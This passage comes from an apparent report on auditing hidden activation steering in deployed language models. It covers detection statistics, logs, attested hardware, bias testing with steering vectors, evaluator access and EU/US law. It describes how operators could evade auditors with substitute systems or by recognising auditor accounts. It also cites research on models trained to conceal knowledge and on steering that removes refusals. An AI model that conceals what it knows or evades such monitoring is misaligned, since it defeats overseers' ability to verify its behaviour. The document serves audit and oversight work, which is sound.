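Arbabi and Kerschbaum applied this to DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight Chinese model, with 100 questions on subjects sensitive in China. The version on DeepSeek's own service deviated significantly from the baselines, but the version on Amazon's cloud did not. Neither version deviated significantly on 100 questions about sensitive US issues. On 50 questions about Meta, the company's own chatbot deviated, but the open version of its underlying model, Llama 4, did not.

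The lender's case is similar, since its assistant also runs on a public model that other companies host. But an auditor using this method couldn't tell whether the lender used steering, a prompt, a filter or further training, because all of them can change replies in the same way. The auditor also has to suspect a particular subject in advance, and the result depends on the baselines. Most of the baseline models in the study were Western, and Arbabi and Kerschbaum say that Eastern ones could give different results.

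A vector that makes every reply warmer would also be hard to distinguish from ordinary differences between models. To rule out such differences, Arbabi and Kerschbaum rely partly on the deviation appearing in one subject and not in others, a pattern that general warmth would not produce. The auditor could avoid this problem by using clean copies of the lender's own base model, with the lender's prompt, as the baseline.

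The evidence on sensitivity comes from fine-tuning. Arbabi and Kerschbaum trained a small Llama model on mixtures of replies from DeepSeek-R1 and Claude. The measured deviation rose with DeepSeek's share of the mixture and was detectable after one pass through the data. It is unknown whether a weak steering vector would be as easy to detect.

Auditors could use a classifier to look for traces of tampering in replies on unrelated subjects, so they wouldn't need to know which subject to suspect. Ashok, Armstrong and May (2026) tested this in *Seamless Deception* on models that hid their knowledge of a topic such as athletes or wars. The classifier predicted from each model's short stories whether the model was concealing something. On models of roughly 8 to 12 billion parameters, it was 98% accurate when the researchers had trained the model to conceal, but only 63% accurate when they had prompted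 it to. On prompted models above 70 billion parameters, it did no better than chance, even after training on replies from the same model.

Ashok and colleagues think the trained models were easy to detect because training made their writing less fluent and more repetitive. They didn't test steering, but if they're right, this kind of detector may also miss a steering vector weak enough to leave the text fluent, at least in large models.

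Word probabilities make a comparison much more sensitive. Suppose a clean copy would begin a reply with "Unfortunately" 20% of the time, and the lender's version 12% of the time. An auditor would need about 325 replies from each version to detect this difference from text alone with 80% power. If they could read the probabilities, they would need only one request to each version, provided the difference exceeded the small numerical differences between servers. The lender could supply these probabilities without handing over its vector.

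### A steering switch

A switch lets the auditor run every test message both ways, which reduces the number of tasks needed. Suppose steering turns 14% of tasks from successes into failures and 4% from failures into successes. The success rate then falls by the same 10 points as before. If s is the share of tasks whose result changes and d is the fall in the success rate, a paired test needs

n = [1.96√s + 0.84√(s − d²)]² / d² ≈ 139

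tasks, with s = 0.18 and d = 0.10. Running each task twice takes about 280 requests, compared with 580 for two separate groups.

The switch also makes affected replies easier to recognise. If the model always chooses its most probable next word, the same message should produce the same text each time. A difference between "on" and "off" replies that exceeds the difference between two "off" replies is then evidence of steering. The auditor no longer needs 290 examples to show that an intervention exists, but still has to send a message that triggers it. If the trigger fires on 0.03% of traffic and the auditor has no information about it, finding it takes about 9,985 random messages.

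The auditor also has to check that "off" turns off all steering. The lender's switch might set the warmth vector's strength to zero but leave another vector stored in a bias. If the model is public, the auditor can compare the "off" replies with those of a clean copy. Outputs alone can't confirm that steering is off in a closed model, because the company controls both versions.

### Logs and configuration

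If the lender records the intervention's version and strength with every reply, the auditor can find affected replies directly, even when steering is rare. If steering affects 0.03% of requests, a log of one million would contain about 300 affected ones, which is enough for the comparison above provided the auditor can rerun them without steering.

The auditor can also use the log to check the promise in the notice. If every customer gets the same setting, the log should show one vector and one strength, or a strength of zero for customers who chose plain replies. A second nonzero strength, used mostly for customers in arrears, would contradict the notice.

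The lender writes these logs itself, and its software may leave entries out. The auditor can send test messages from ordinary accounts, note the times, and later look for the matching entries. If the software drops 5% of entries at random, 59 test messages give a 95% chance of finding at least one missing entry (ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4). The test fails if the lender can recognise the auditor's accounts and log their messages correctly.

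In Charnock and colleagues' levels of disclosure, a company at the minimal level reveals its system prompt and the tools the model can use. At the substantial level, it also reveals settings that apply while the model runs. Steering vectors, strengths and detectors logically belong with those settings, so an audit contract should name them.

### Full white-box access

With white-box access, the auditor can recover a steering vector without relying on the lender's description. The auditor compares the lender's system with a clean copy layer by layer, as in the engineers' inventory check, and subtracts the clean copy's activations from the system's at the first layer where they differ. If the clean copy computes (2, 1, 1) for a token and the lender's system computes (2, 2, 0), the intervention adds (0, 1, −1).

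How the difference varies across many tokens shows what kind of steering the system uses. If the difference is the same at every token, the system adds a constant vector. If it keeps its direction but varies in size, the strength adapts to the text. If it appears only in certain contexts, for example when a customer mentions money worries, the steering is conditional. The auditor can compare the recovered direction with the file whose hash appears in the intervention record.

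The auditor can also examine a detector directly. Gradients measure how much each number in the model affects a chosen result, here the detector's score, so the auditor can use them to search for text that sets off the detector, including harmless requests that set it off by mistake. This is far more efficient than sending 9,985 random messages.

Even with white-box access, an auditor cannot tell from the activations whether someone in marketing wanted to sell more loans or whether customers borrow more because of the steering.

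### Confirming that the tested system is the one in use

The lender could give the auditor a well-behaved copy of the system and use different steering settings for customers. This could also happen by accident. An engineer might raise the steering strength on the live servers after a complaint and forget to update the test system.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that auditors build statistical signatures of a model to confirm that the audited version matches the deployed one. A signature could be the pattern of replies or word probabilities on a fixed set of messages. It would catch general changes but miss steering that those messages don't trigger. Several other checks can catch some of the steering it misses.

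The auditor computes hashes of the weights, the vector and the serving code on the test machine, then on the live servers. Matching hashes show that the files are the same, but they don't show that the running program uses them. The program could load a second vector from elsewhere, or read the steering strength from a setting that someone changes while it runs.

In a tamper-evident log, each entry contains a hash of the previous one, so changing an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. If the auditor keeps a copy of the latest hash every week, the lender can't change entries from earlier weeks unnoticed. The auditor can't tell from the chain whether an entry was true when the software wrote it, or whether the software recorded every reply.

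**Attested hardware.** A security chip measures the software a server loads and signs the result with a key the operator can't read. The auditor checks the signature and compares the measurement with that of an approved version. This shows which program started on that server, but the lender could send some customers to a different server. The approved program might also accept a new steering strength after it starts, so the measurement has to cover the strength too, or the program has to refuse any change.

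The auditor can make unannounced checks by sending messages from ordinary accounts on random days, running the same messages on the approved system, and comparing the replies. If the lender used a different steering strength on 10% of days, 12 random checks a year would have a 72% chance of falling on at least one of those days (1 − 0.9¹²), and 29 checks would have a 95% chance. If the lender changed the strength only for customers in arrears, the auditor would need accounts that appear to be in arrears, and someone at the lender would have to create them without telling the engineers.

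These checks work best together. Attestation ties a server to a program, unannounced messages test what customers receive, and logs connect each reply to its settings. Brundage and colleagues reserve tamper-evident logs across a company's infrastructure, attested hardware and regular unannounced inspections for their highest level of assurance. They consider that level infeasible today, but they have in mind a large developer determined to deceive its auditors. A lender with a few servers could adopt simple versions of the hashes, logs and random checks now.

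### Steering as an auditor's own tool

An auditor can also use steering to examine a model, whether or not its operator steers it. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2026) introduces such a test for bias. A conventional black-box test changes a word in the input, such as "male" to "female", and compares the results. The steering test instead changes the model's internal representation of gender while keeping the input text the same.

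Their method has six steps, which they illustrate with a bank that uses a language model to rate loan applicants as good or bad credit risks:

1. The auditor describes how the bank uses the model.
2. The auditor sets a requirement, in this case that gender must not affect the rating.
3. The auditor writes test inputs. Cyberey and colleagues turned 1,000 applicant profiles from a German dataset into text and marked gender as unknown.
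4. The auditor extracts a gender vector from separate texts that contain gendered words and stereotypes.
5. The auditor steers each profile from one end of the gender direction to the other and records the rating.
6. The auditor measures how far the ratings move and compares the result with a limit.

In the fifth step, the researchers first remove whatever gender signal the profile already carries, then add a controlled amount:

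h' = h − ρv̂ + λv

The gender vector is v, v̂ is v scaled to length one, and ρ is the activation h's distance from a neutral average along v̂. The strength λ runs from −1 (masculine) to +1 (feminine) in steps of 0.2. In a three-number example with a neutral average of zero and v = (0, 1, 0), the activation (2, 3, 1) first becomes (2, 0, 1). Steering then changes it to values from (2, −1, 1) at λ = −1 to (2, 1, 1) at λ = +1. Because every profile starts from the neutral point, gender clues in an applicant's job or hobbies don't distort the comparison.

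The researchers fit a straight line through the ratings at the different strengths and use its slope as the sensitivity score. The model passes if the slope is close enough to zero. The auditor has to choose that limit in advance, and should also examine individual slopes, because opposite effects on two groups of applicants could cancel out in the average.

The table gives the results for credit scoring. The "names" column comes from a separate black-box test in which applicants had first names that parents almost always give to only one sex. Scores are in percentage points, and a negative score means the model was less likely to classify women as bad risks.

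| Model | Gender stated in the text | Strongly gendered names | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.69 | −4.26 | −5.11 |
| Ministral-8B | −1.16 | −2.94 | −2.36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.30 | −0.91 | −1.17 |
| Fin-Llama3-8B | +1.10 | −1.84 | −3.66 |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the ordinary test found almost no bias, while steering found a clear dependence on gender. The names test supports the steering result because it used only text and gave a similar score. For Fin-Llama3-8B, a model adapted to finance, the ordinary test's score had the opposite sign.

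Steering also had little effect on the rest of the assessment. It changed the influence of the most important financial variables, such as credit history and savings, by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, while inserting names changed it by up to 0.07. In university admissions and medical questions, most models showed little bias with either method, so steering doesn't indicate bias in every domain.

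However, the steering score may overstate how differently the model treats typical applicants. When Cyberey and colleagues widened the names test to include names that parents give to one sex at least 90% of the time, Llama's score shrank from −4.26 to −1.26. The score is also a rate of change along an internal direction, so the columns don't measure exactly the same thing. An auditor could use the steering score to decide where to look for bias, then measure the effect with realistic applications.

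The result of an audit also depends on the texts used to build the steering vector. In a simulated criminal trial, researchers steered Saul-7B, a legal model, towards its representation of black speakers. Its tendency to convict rose by 19.66 points with a vector built from one set of texts and by 4.62 points with a vector built from another. Both results showed bias in the same direction, but a regulator might react very differently to 5 points and 20. Stating the speaker's race in the prompt had the opposite effect to steering, making all four models less likely to convict black speakers. The researchers suggest that the models may not have associated the dialect texts with the racial groups given in the dataset's labels.

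All the models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the method assumes that a concept such as race lies along one direction. An auditor using the method should also test random and shuffled directions as controls, for the reasons *STEERCHECK* gives.

The lender's auditor could use this method to see whether the warmth vector makes the assistant more sensitive to a customer's age. The auditor would vary the strength of an age vector and measure how the probability of offering extra time changes, first with the warmth vector off and then with it on. If the slope rises from 0.5 to 3 points, the warmth vector has increased the model's dependence on age. Because two vectors together can have effects that neither has alone, the auditor should confirm the result with ordinary messages from customers of different ages.

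### Steering in developers' own assessments

Developers also use steering to check their tools' findings about a model before release. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers trained one copy of the model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from that description. The better the rebuilt activation matches the original, the more information the description must contain.

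In one case, an early version of the model answered an English message in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had classified the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the team to faulty training data in which only the prompts had been translated into English. The descriptions can contain false details, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods, including steering.

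In one test, researchers used steering to check a description of a model's activations. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the description suggested that the model planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words. They then converted the original and edited descriptions into activations and used the difference as a steering vector. When they added this vector, the model often ended its next line with "mouse" or "house", so the description had captured something that affected the output. The steering worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd.

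This kind of check requires access to activations, so an outsider with only a chat window can't repeat it. Anthropic released its training code and trained versions for several open models, so other researchers can test the method, but not Anthropic's findings about Opus 4.6.

### Security and trade secrets

Companies have legitimate reasons to limit access. Charnock and colleagues warn that even a model's word probabilities can reveal details such as its size, and that deeper access might let someone reconstruct parts of the model. An evaluator who learned how to bypass a safeguard could misuse or leak that knowledge.

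They think that technical, legal and physical safeguards can probably control most of these risks. A company can let evaluators examine activations through a programming interface while the weights stay on its servers. It can also give them temporary accounts, limit each person to the information their task requires, and record what they open. Evaluators can read the most sensitive documents on site, under a confidentiality agreement.

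An auditor could also use a secure enclave, a sealed part of a processor where the auditor's test and a company's model can run without either side seeing the other's secrets. Brundage and colleagues report that OpenMined tested such a system with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small models that weren't in commercial use.

The arguments for deeper access are also strong. Apollo Research (2026) argues that without it, outsiders may soon struggle to verify rigorous claims about whether people can keep control of advanced models. Apollo has an interest in wider access because its business is evaluating AI systems, but the sample-size calculations above also support deeper access for detecting rare steering.

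Time also limits what an auditor can verify. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, according to Charnock and colleagues, but two outside teams had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a week, an auditor may be able to test the settings a company discloses, but probably can't search for others.

The lender needs to keep much less secret than Anthropic does. Its model is public, and its steering vector would be of little use to a criminal. It mainly needs to protect its customers' financial details. The auditor can freely examine the model's activations on invented messages, and can read real transcripts on the lender's premises after the lender removes names and account numbers.

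### Graded assurance

Readers of an audit report need to know how much the auditor checked and how much the company asserted. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for developers of the most capable models. Their cost and timing estimates, from January 2026, are very uncertain.

| Level | Main evidence | What could still escape the auditors | Estimated cost and readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
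| 1, limited | Several weeks or months of black-box tests, plus statements from the company | Any intentional concealment | $300,000–$600,000; possible now |
| 2, moderate | Months of grey-box tests, interviews, and a check that the audited model is the deployed one | Hidden systems and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more; early to mid-2026 |
| 3, high | White-box access and continuous monitoring over several years | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year; perhaps early 2027 |
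| 4, very high | Tamper-evident logs, attested hardware and unannounced inspections by several teams | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year; perhaps late 2027 |

They recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Suppose a company claims that it uses no hidden steering. At level 1, auditors would largely have to take its word. At level 2, they could remove the interventions the company disclosed and look for remaining differences, but they might miss a separate system for a few customers. They would need at least level 3 to conclude firmly that no hidden steering exists.

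Even the cheapest of these audits examines a frontier system, and the higher levels also cover more of the company that built it. An audit of one vector in one public model should cost far less, and the lender can offer white-box access using existing technology. The lender's auditor should still state what kind of access it had, when it ran the checks and which changes would make the findings obsolete. Brundage and colleagues recommend that findings expire automatically when such changes occur.

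### The pledges on embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company and give them access like that of employees. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. On 29 September, executives of six companies, including Google and Meta, signed a White House document with a voluntary pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

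Anthropic's arrangement with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, took effect in October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

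Anthropic also plans two lower tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need permission to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without permission, subject to redactions.

METR's access could in principle extend to a hidden steering system, but not to customer data or model architecture. METR might therefore be able to confirm that a safeguard exists, but not check which customers it affects or how many it flags by mistake. It is also unclear whether Anthropic would treat the details of a steering vector as part of the architecture.

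OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The four will receive access to resources such as source code, model checkpoints and monitoring systems, depending on the task. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised. Apollo can publish unfavourable findings, and OpenAI can't demand redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

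The initial OpenAI assessments focus on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. Goodfire's interpretability researchers will examine model internals, which could reveal steering, but the stated focus doesn't include interventions in products that customers use.

Independence is another concern, because the companies choose their evaluators. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic named Accenture, an existing business partner, as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for its work. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

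Employees may also hesitate to speak to outsiders. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for violating its policies on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Such hesitation matters for audits of steering because an employee may be the only source of a clue about a rare trigger.

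Better access also doesn't make the tests reliable. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that results hold outside the settings where evaluators test a model. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, added that results vary more as an evaluation widens from a model to a whole system. An audit of steering faces this problem because it has to cover the whole running product.

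The pledges apply to companies that develop AI models, so they don't give the lender's auditor any rights. The auditor has to secure them in its contract with the lender, and METR's terms are a reasonable starting point. Under those terms, the lender couldn't veto findings, and the auditor could tell readers which parts of the system it wasn't allowed to see.

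## What current laws and standards require

No law written for activation steering gives the lender's auditor access, so the auditor has to negotiate it by contract. As of late 2026, none of the laws and standards below appears to mention steering. Several still apply to it indirectly because they regulate changes to a model, the risks of an AI system, or what a company tells its customers. For each one, the lender needs to know whether steering triggers a duty, what the lender must document or disclose, and who checks compliance.

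Suppose the lender has customers in both the European Union and the United States. In the EU, the main law is the AI Act of 2024. Apart from its ban on manipulative AI, the Act mostly regulates companies according to their role and how their system is used, so the lender first has to work out its role.

### Who is responsible for a steered system

The AI Act separates AI models from the AI systems that companies build on them. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the current definitions of "provider" and "deployer". A provider develops a model or system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority.

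The lender is both. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give the example of an organisation that becomes a provider by developing a chatbot in-house and putting it into service under its own name. The lender didn't train the model, but it is the legal provider of the assistant whether or not it uses the warmth vector.

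If the lender had bought a finished assistant, modified it and offered it under its own name, it would also be the provider of the new system. The Commission gives new training data as its example of a modification. The example isn't exhaustive, so steering could plausibly count too, but no court appears to have decided this.

None of this makes the lender the provider of the underlying model. The model's developer has separate, heavier duties, and a guideline about computing power determines whether steering could transfer them to the lender.

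### The one-third threshold

A general-purpose AI model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, can perform a wide range of tasks. The Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies such a model becomes its provider. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a modifier becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, which means large-scale risk from the most advanced models. The Commission treats it as an indication of such a change if the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

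To see how far steering is from this threshold, suppose the lender used a model with 70 billion parameters that its developer had trained on 15 trillion tokens. The lender's 200 customer messages, each with a warm and a plain reply, give 400 texts. If each text has 1,000 tokens, the engineers run 400,000 tokens through the model to compute the vector. (These numbers are invented.)

A model performs about two operations per parameter for every token it reads, one multiplication and one addition. The cost of computing the vector is therefore about

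2 × (70 × 10⁹) × (4 × 10⁵) = 5.6 × 10¹⁶ operations

Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, because the computer also has to calculate how to adjust each weight. The original training cost about

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

A third of that is 2.1 × 10²⁴, which is 37.5 million times the compute needed for the vector. Computing a new vector every second for a year would still not reach the threshold.

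A smaller model wouldn't narrow the gap. If N is the number of parameters, T the number of training tokens and t the number of tokens used for the vector, the ratio is

(6NT / 3) / (2Nt) = T / t

The size of the model cancels out, leaving 15 trillion divided by 400,000.

A modifier who doesn't know and can't estimate how much compute was used to train the original model uses a fixed threshold instead. The threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. Even the lower figure is about 600,000 times the compute used to create the lender's vector.

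The lender's compute may not count toward the threshold. For models without systemic risk, the guidelines include only compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters, and steering at run time updates none. If the engineers stored the same vector in a bias, they would change a parameter, and the 5.6 × 10¹⁶ operations might count, but they would still be far below the threshold.

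The Commission chose compute because companies can estimate it fairly easily, and because a modification that uses a lot of it probably uses a lot of data and changes the model substantially. It calls compute an imperfect proxy for a model's generality and capabilities. Compute is a particularly poor proxy in the case of steering, because the size of the effect depends little on how much compute it takes to find the vector. A study published in *Science*, for example, reduced refusal with a method that takes less than a minute.

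The guidelines leave some room for such cases because the one-third figure is only indicative and the Commission expects to assess each case individually. Someone who used steering to remove refusals from one of the most advanced open-weight models could significantly change its systemic risk with almost no compute. The Commission could then argue that the general test applies even though the compute used was below one third. The Commission's *General FAQ* supports the opposite reading, since it describes modifiers as becoming providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they use more than a third of the original compute. Neither the guidelines nor the FAQ binds the courts.

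Even if the lender became a provider of the model, its duties would be limited to the modification. It would have to add information about the changes and any new training data to the existing documentation.

### What the model's developer must document

The EU AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Providers must keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. For models already on the market by that date, providers have until August 2027 to comply.

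A developer that steers its own model probably has to document the steering. The European Commission treats all later development by the same provider as part of the same model's lifecycle and expects the documentation to stay up to date throughout. For models with systemic risk, Annex XI of the AI Act also requires a description of "model adaptations, including alignment and fine-tuning", where applicable, and that phrase comfortably covers steering. For other models, a developer could more easily argue that a setting in its serving software isn't "development" of the model.

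Users wouldn't learn about the steering from this documentation. Authorities can request the technical file, and businesses that build on the model receive a separate set of information. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence don't have to prepare either, unless the model has systemic risk. The lender may therefore be steering a model for which nobody had to prepare this documentation.

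Providers of models with systemic risk must also assess and reduce that risk. The Act presumes systemic risk when a model was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers can demonstrate compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. Those who don't follow it must show the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, how they comply by other means, and can expect more questions, including about modifications to their models.

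The safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), comes close to describing the safeguard that Anthropic planned for Claude Fable 5. It lists "fine-tuning the model to refuse certain requests or provide unhelpful responses" as an example of a safety mitigation. Steering could produce the same behaviour. A company that signed the code must describe all its safety mitigations and their limitations in a report to the AI Office before it puts a model on the market. The company could follow this rule and still hide the mitigation from the people who receive weaker answers because of it.

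Under the same chapter, companies must give independent evaluators access to the version of the model with the fewest safety mitigations, unless they can show that the model is at least as safe as a suitable reference model. If a safeguard works by steering, this access could let evaluators test the model with and without it.

The code requires companies to give the AI Office the system prompt, but its list of what they must provide doesn't mention steering vectors, strengths or detectors. A developer could therefore remove an instruction from a document the code expressly requires by moving it from the prompt into a steering vector.

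GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* offers a way to limit this gap. It argues that a model specification, which describes how a developer intends its model to behave, is meant to help the AI Office judge whether the developer's safeguards are appropriate. On that reading, the specification must include all intended behaviour significantly relevant to systemic risk, so it would have to reflect any steering vector that affected such behaviour. A vector that favoured a sponsor's headphones could probably be left out, because it has little to do with systemic risk.

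### The Commission's power to inspect a model

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can request information, evaluate a model, require a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model, and fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the access the European Commission can demand for an evaluation. This includes source code, model weights, the hosting infrastructure and "access to inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model". A model's activations are part of its state while it runs, so the Commission could presumably read them, switch off a steering vector or apply one of its own. The quoted wording is the closest the rules discussed here come to addressing steering.

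The Commission's access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, but it can match or exceed what the provider gives its own employees. The Commission may also require the provider to turn off logs that would reveal what the Commission's evaluators are testing. This addresses a weakness of private audits, in which a company that recognises the auditor's accounts can treat them differently.

The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations on its behalf. When choosing them, it must consider contracts they had in the previous 12 months with any provider, including the one being evaluated. In urgent cases involving a risk of serious damage, the Commission can temporarily keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings to impose a fine.

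These powers apply to providers of general-purpose models, so the Commission can't use them to inspect the lender's vector unless the lender becomes such a provider. National market surveillance authorities supervise most AI systems, but the AI Office supervises a system when the same company provides both the system and its model, as when a developer runs a chatbot on its own model. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Digital Omnibus amendments of July 2026 expanded the AI Office's enforcement role.

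A business that builds on someone else's model can file a reasoned complaint with the AI Office if it suspects that the developer has broken its duties, for example by leaving required information out of the documentation.

### What users must learn

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required providers to design interactive systems so that people are told they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The disclosure must be clear and come no later than the first interaction. The lender's notice meets this requirement with its opening sentence, "You are chatting with an AI assistant, not a person". Article 50 doesn't require the next sentence, which explains that the lender has made the assistant sound friendly.

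The legal duty is to inform people that they are interacting with AI. One could argue from the rule's purpose that the duty should be wider. The European Commission explains that the information should help people avoid relying too much on AI and adjust their trust accordingly, and knowing that a company has steered the model towards warmth would help with that. But a court would have to read the duty much more broadly to extend it to how the model works.

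Providers must also mark AI-generated text in a form that software can detect, with exceptions such as standard editing. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, explains that this duty starts on 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market before 2 August 2026. The mark shows that a machine wrote the text, but not whether anyone steered the model.

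Another part of Article 50 requires deployers to tell people about emotion recognition, but it probably does not cover marketing's proposed distress trigger. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a person's physical or behavioural characteristics, whereas the trigger would infer worry from the content of typed messages. If the lender moved the assistant to the telephone and analysed customers' voices, it would probably have to tell them about the detector.

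The European Commission (2026) approved the content of the Article 50 guidelines on 20 July, but they apply only after formal adoption in all EU languages. The duties in Article 50 don't depend on the guidelines. A system that complies with Article 50 can still be unlawful in other respects.

General consumer law may require more disclosure than the AI Act. Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a trader misleads customers by omission if it leaves out material information that the average consumer needs to make an informed decision, and the omission leads or is likely to lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. A shopping assistant that secretly promotes a sponsor's product could meet this test even if the AI Act's ban on manipulation doesn't apply. The lender's uniform warmth probably wouldn't meet it unless it changed what customers borrow.

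### High-risk systems and substantial modification

The AI Act's heaviest duties for AI systems apply to high-risk uses, such as assessing a person's creditworthiness. Providers of these systems must manage risks, keep technical documentation and logs, allow human oversight, and meet accuracy requirements. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 changed when these duties start (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). The duties for uses such as credit and recruitment now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products covered by EU safety law start on 2 August 2028.

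The lender's assistant answers questions and doesn't assess credit, so it is probably not high-risk. That would change if the lender used it to judge which customers can afford a loan. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, gives a similar example from recruitment, in which a company that uses a general-purpose system to rank job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has changed the system's purpose, even though it hasn't altered the model. Steering doesn't affect that classification.

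Steering matters more once a system is already high-risk, because it may count as a substantial modification under the Act. A change qualifies if it comes after the system enters the market or service, the provider did not foresee it in the initial conformity assessment, and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. A substantially modified system needs a new conformity assessment, which checks that it meets those requirements. If a customer makes the modification, the customer can become the new provider.

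The definition of a substantial modification depends on a change's effects, so it can cover steering without naming it. Schnurr describes an employer that changes the scoring weights and lowers the shortlist cut-off through a vendor's settings page. This may change the risk without any change to the code or training data, and it is unclear whether it counts as a substantial modification. The same uncertainty applies to changing the steering strength. If steering made a credit model less accurate for older applicants without changing its purpose, there would be a strong case for a new assessment.

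Schnurr points out that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the initial assessment, which affects which later changes count as planned. A vendor could have its credit system assessed at every steering strength from 0 to 0.5. Moving from 0.2 to 0.4 would then be a planned change, but raising the strength to 1 would not. A broad assessment costs more at the start, and its value depends on how well the tests cover the range.

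Changing one system can also cause problems in another. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital's risk-scoring system receives a planned update that makes it more accurate for elderly patients. An early-warning system that relies on its scores then performs worse, although nobody has changed it. The lender could face this problem if its assistant summarised conversations for a separate credit model. A warmth vector might make the summaries more favourable, which would change the credit model's decisions.

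Schnurr wrote the paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe, in a series that received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. These companies have an interest in how strictly regulators apply the rules, but the difficulty the paper identifies is clear from the Act's wording. Deciding whether a modification is substantial requires comparing the system with a version that has been assessed, and an ordinary support assistant has no such version. The concept therefore doesn't cover the lender's warmth vector.

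The new duties won't necessarily require an outside auditor either. For most of the listed uses, including credit, the provider does the conformity assessment itself. National authorities can investigate but don't approve each system beforehand.

### Deception by omission in the United States

The United States has no federal statute like the AI Act. For the lender, the most relevant federal rule is section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive commercial practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can enforce it against most businesses but not against banks, which other regulators oversee under similar rules.

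The FTC's 1983 policy statement describes deception as a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably, and that is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. Silence alone usually makes a weaker case for deception than a half-truth does. If the lender tells customers that it uses "the same setting for every customer" but applies a stronger vector to those in arrears, the claim is false. If it describes the assistant as impartial but steers it towards its own loans, it omits a fact that contradicts that impression.

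A lender that makes no claim about its assistant is harder to accuse of deception, but a practice can be unfair without being deceptive. International Harvester's tractors could spray hot fuel when someone opened the fuel cap, and in 1984 the FTC decided that the company's failure to warn farmers was unfair but not deceptive. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

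A steering vector that made the assistant confirm wrong due dates could meet this test. Customers would pay late fees, and they couldn't reasonably avoid an error that the lender's own assistant had confirmed. A vector that only added a few friendly phrases would cause no comparable injury. The law applies to the effect on customers, whatever technique produced it.

Section 5 of the FTC Act doesn't require companies to record their use of steering. The FTC normally investigates after a complaint or a news report, and steering that customers can't see is unlikely to prompt either. Without a log of the settings behind each reply, investigators might also be unable to tell what a particular customer's assistant was doing.

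### State laws and the White House accord

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The example model above was trained with about one-sixteenth of that. Developers with annual revenue of more than $500 million have the heaviest duties, including publishing a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people.

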